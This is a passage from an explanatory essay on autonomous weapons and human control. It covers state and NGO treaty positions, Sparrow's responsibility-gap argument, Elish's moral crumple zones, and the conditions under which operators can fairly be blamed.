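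The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, wants a treaty that would prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restrict all others. The ICRC said it "regrets" that the conference failed to begin negotiations on such a treaty, according to Anews.

Stop Killer Robots wants similar prohibitions and uses the stronger phrase "meaningful human control", which the British campaign group Article 36 introduced in 2013. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots told the experts that real accountability is possible only where such control exists. Human Rights Watch would prohibit weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control, and would regulate the others so that people can use them only with such control.

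Russia told the preparatory meeting in September that existing law applies fully to autonomous weapons. It saw no convincing argument for further restrictions and expected the weapons to reduce the harm of war. Russia called human control an important element in complying with the law, but said that its forms "should be left up to states to decide". Each state using these weapons, including Russia, whose drone killed three people in Zaporizhzhia, would then judge for itself whether it had enough control.

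The United States prefers national guidelines to a treaty and asked for flexibility in the Geneva text on human judgement, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. Its case for "judgment" over "control" has some force, because an operator can't control an ordinary homing missile after launch but can exercise good judgement about when to fire it. If "control" meant constant physical control, requiring it would rule out many weapons that armies have used lawfully for decades.

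Most campaigners do not use the word so strictly. Human Rights Watch accepts that looser rules may be legitimate for weapons, such as Phalanx, that shoot down incoming missiles under supervision. The two sides are therefore closer on these weapons than they sound. They differ most over weapons that search for people, or for vehicles with people in them, after the operator can no longer intervene. Campaigners would prohibit many of these, whereas the Pentagon would let senior officials approve them one at a time.

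Neither phrase settles a case like the Tornado. The crew authorised the shot, had about a minute and knew the procedures, so an army could have claimed that they exercised both judgement and control. A rule would have to address whether they had any way to discover that the label on the screen was wrong.

### Robert Sparrow and the missing culprit

In *Killer Robots*, a 2007 article, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that armies should not use fully autonomous weapons because nobody could fairly be held responsible for what the weapons did. He started from the view that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death. He then imagined an aircraft, directed by advanced AI, that deliberately bombs soldiers who have clearly surrendered.

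Sparrow considers who might be responsible for the attack. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. If it learns and makes its own choices, they can't foresee everything it will do, and they can no more answer for all its actions than parents can for everything their grown children do. The commander sent the aircraft on its mission but did not choose this attack. The more freely the weapon chooses its targets, the less the commander's orders explain the result. The machine can't be held responsible in a useful sense, because nobody can punish something that does not suffer. Sparrow compares the situation to the use of child soldiers, whom commanders do not fully control and who are not fully responsible for their acts.

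The usual reply is that the commander is responsible for deciding to use the weapon. Marcus Schulzke argued in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013) that armies already divide responsibility among people at different levels, who limit what those below them may do. Politicians and generals decide whether to have a weapon, designers decide how it works, and a commander decides where to send it. Each can answer for their own decision, even if none of them chose the final target.

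Sparrow anticipated part of this reply. An army could hold the commander responsible, as it would an officer who fires long-range artillery knowing that some shells will miss. He thought this unfair for a truly autonomous weapon, because its attacks are choices and not just misses. Whether he is right depends largely on how well the commander can predict the weapon. If tests show that a drone confuses lorries with tanks in one case out of ten, an officer who sends it over a busy road knows roughly what risk civilians will face. If a weapon has passed every test and then behaves in a way nobody could have expected, the officer is much less responsible.

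Most current weapons are closer to the first case. Sparrow's argument doesn't excuse the people who sent a drone to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, because they could foresee the danger to civilians without knowing which object the software would choose. The problem he describes becomes more serious when a weapon's makers withhold its test results, or when the weapon has learned in ways that even they can't explain.

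The law also has a gap, because the doctrine of *command responsibility* does not easily apply to autonomous weapons. Under this doctrine, military commanders can be criminally responsible for their subordinates' crimes if they knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to prevent or punish them, but a weapon can't commit a crime. Prosecutors would usually have to show that the commander personally committed a crime, for example by knowingly launching a weapon that could not distinguish soldiers from civilians. An officer who trusted a well-tested weapon in good faith would probably be innocent, as would one whose ordinary missile malfunctioned.

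That leaves some deaths for which no one is criminally responsible, which also happens in wars without autonomous weapons. The state can still owe compensation if its forces broke the law, and an army can dismiss an officer who was careless but committed no crime. These remedies meet part of Sparrow's demand, but they don't help much if the state refuses to admit what happened or if the weapon kept no record of why it attacked.

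### Madeleine Elish and the nearest operator

Sparrow worried that nobody would be responsible, while the anthropologist Madeleine Elish described the danger that the wrong person would be blamed. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argued that an operator can absorb the blame for an accident and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Operators are easy to blame because they touched the controls last, even if the system gave them little real control.

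Elish's examples include Three Mile Island and Air France Flight 447. In both, public accounts concentrated on mistakes by the people at the controls. Those people had made mistakes, but they were working with confusing displays and with automation that had suddenly left them to deal with a problem. Elish argued that people tend to assign responsibility as if the operator still had as much control as someone running the machine by hand, though she did not claim that operators are always innocent.

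The recommended reprimand of the Patriot tactical director fits this description fairly well, because an order to prepare led to a launch. The Gettysburg's captain is a harder case, because investigators thought he had enough information to hold fire despite the faulty equipment.

A rule that requires an operator could make the danger worse. An army might satisfy the rule by putting a person in front of the screen and giving that person 20 seconds for each target. The operator would prevent few mistakes, and the commanders who set the pace could blame the operator for approving a bad target. This is the best reason to insist on "meaningful" control, provided that the rule specifies the conditions that make control meaningful.

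### What operators need before anyone can blame them

It is fair to hold operators responsible for failing to stop a weapon only if they had the time, information, authority and training to stop it. The American directive addresses all four, but leaves important details open.

| What the operator needs | What the directive requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Time | A supervised weapon lets the operator intervene before "unacceptable levels of damage occur" | How many seconds or minutes that is |
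| Information | Clear feedback on the state of the system | Whether the operator can check a target against an independent source |
| Authority | Clear procedures for switching functions off | Whether the operator may refuse without asking a superior |
| Training | Certification and periodic review | How many planted mistakes an operator must catch |

When a condition for responsibility is missing, operators may still be responsible for an earlier decision. The crew of a Phalanx can't fairly be held responsible for failing to stop a one-second burst, but they can be for switching the gun to automatic while a friendly ship was in the line of fire, if they knew the ship was there and had time to look.

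Operators with the authority to refuse an engagement also need some protection when they use it. They will sometimes cancel a correct engagement, and an army that punishes every such mistake teaches them to approve everything. A rule could protect a refusal that was reasonable given what the operator could see, even if the target later turned out to be real. This protection would be riskiest in missile defence, where a mistaken refusal can let a missile through.

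Accident investigators sometimes use a *substitution test* to judge whether an operator's mistake was reasonable. They ask whether other people with the same training would have done the same in the same position. An army could run this test in a simulator, mixing false targets with real ones so that crews do not know what to look for. Suppose 20 crews see what the accused crew saw, and 17 of them fire. Punishing the crew that was on duty would then do little to prevent the next accident, and investigators should look at the training and the display. If only two of the 20 fire, the accused crew's own conduct explains much more of the mistake. The test also reduces hindsight bias, because the substitute crews do not know the outcome.

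The four conditions apply to honest mistakes and do not excuse people who know that they are attacking civilians. An operator who recognises a school on the screen knows that attacking it is wrong even if the interface is poor, and soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders.

For those mistakes, a rule could require an officer to certify, before a weapon goes into use, that its crew has all four. An officer who signed without checking would share responsibility for what followed, and one who refused to sign would give the army a reason to fix the problem before using the weapon. Vice Admiral Wikoff accepted similar responsibility for the Gettysburg, but only after the cruiser had fired.
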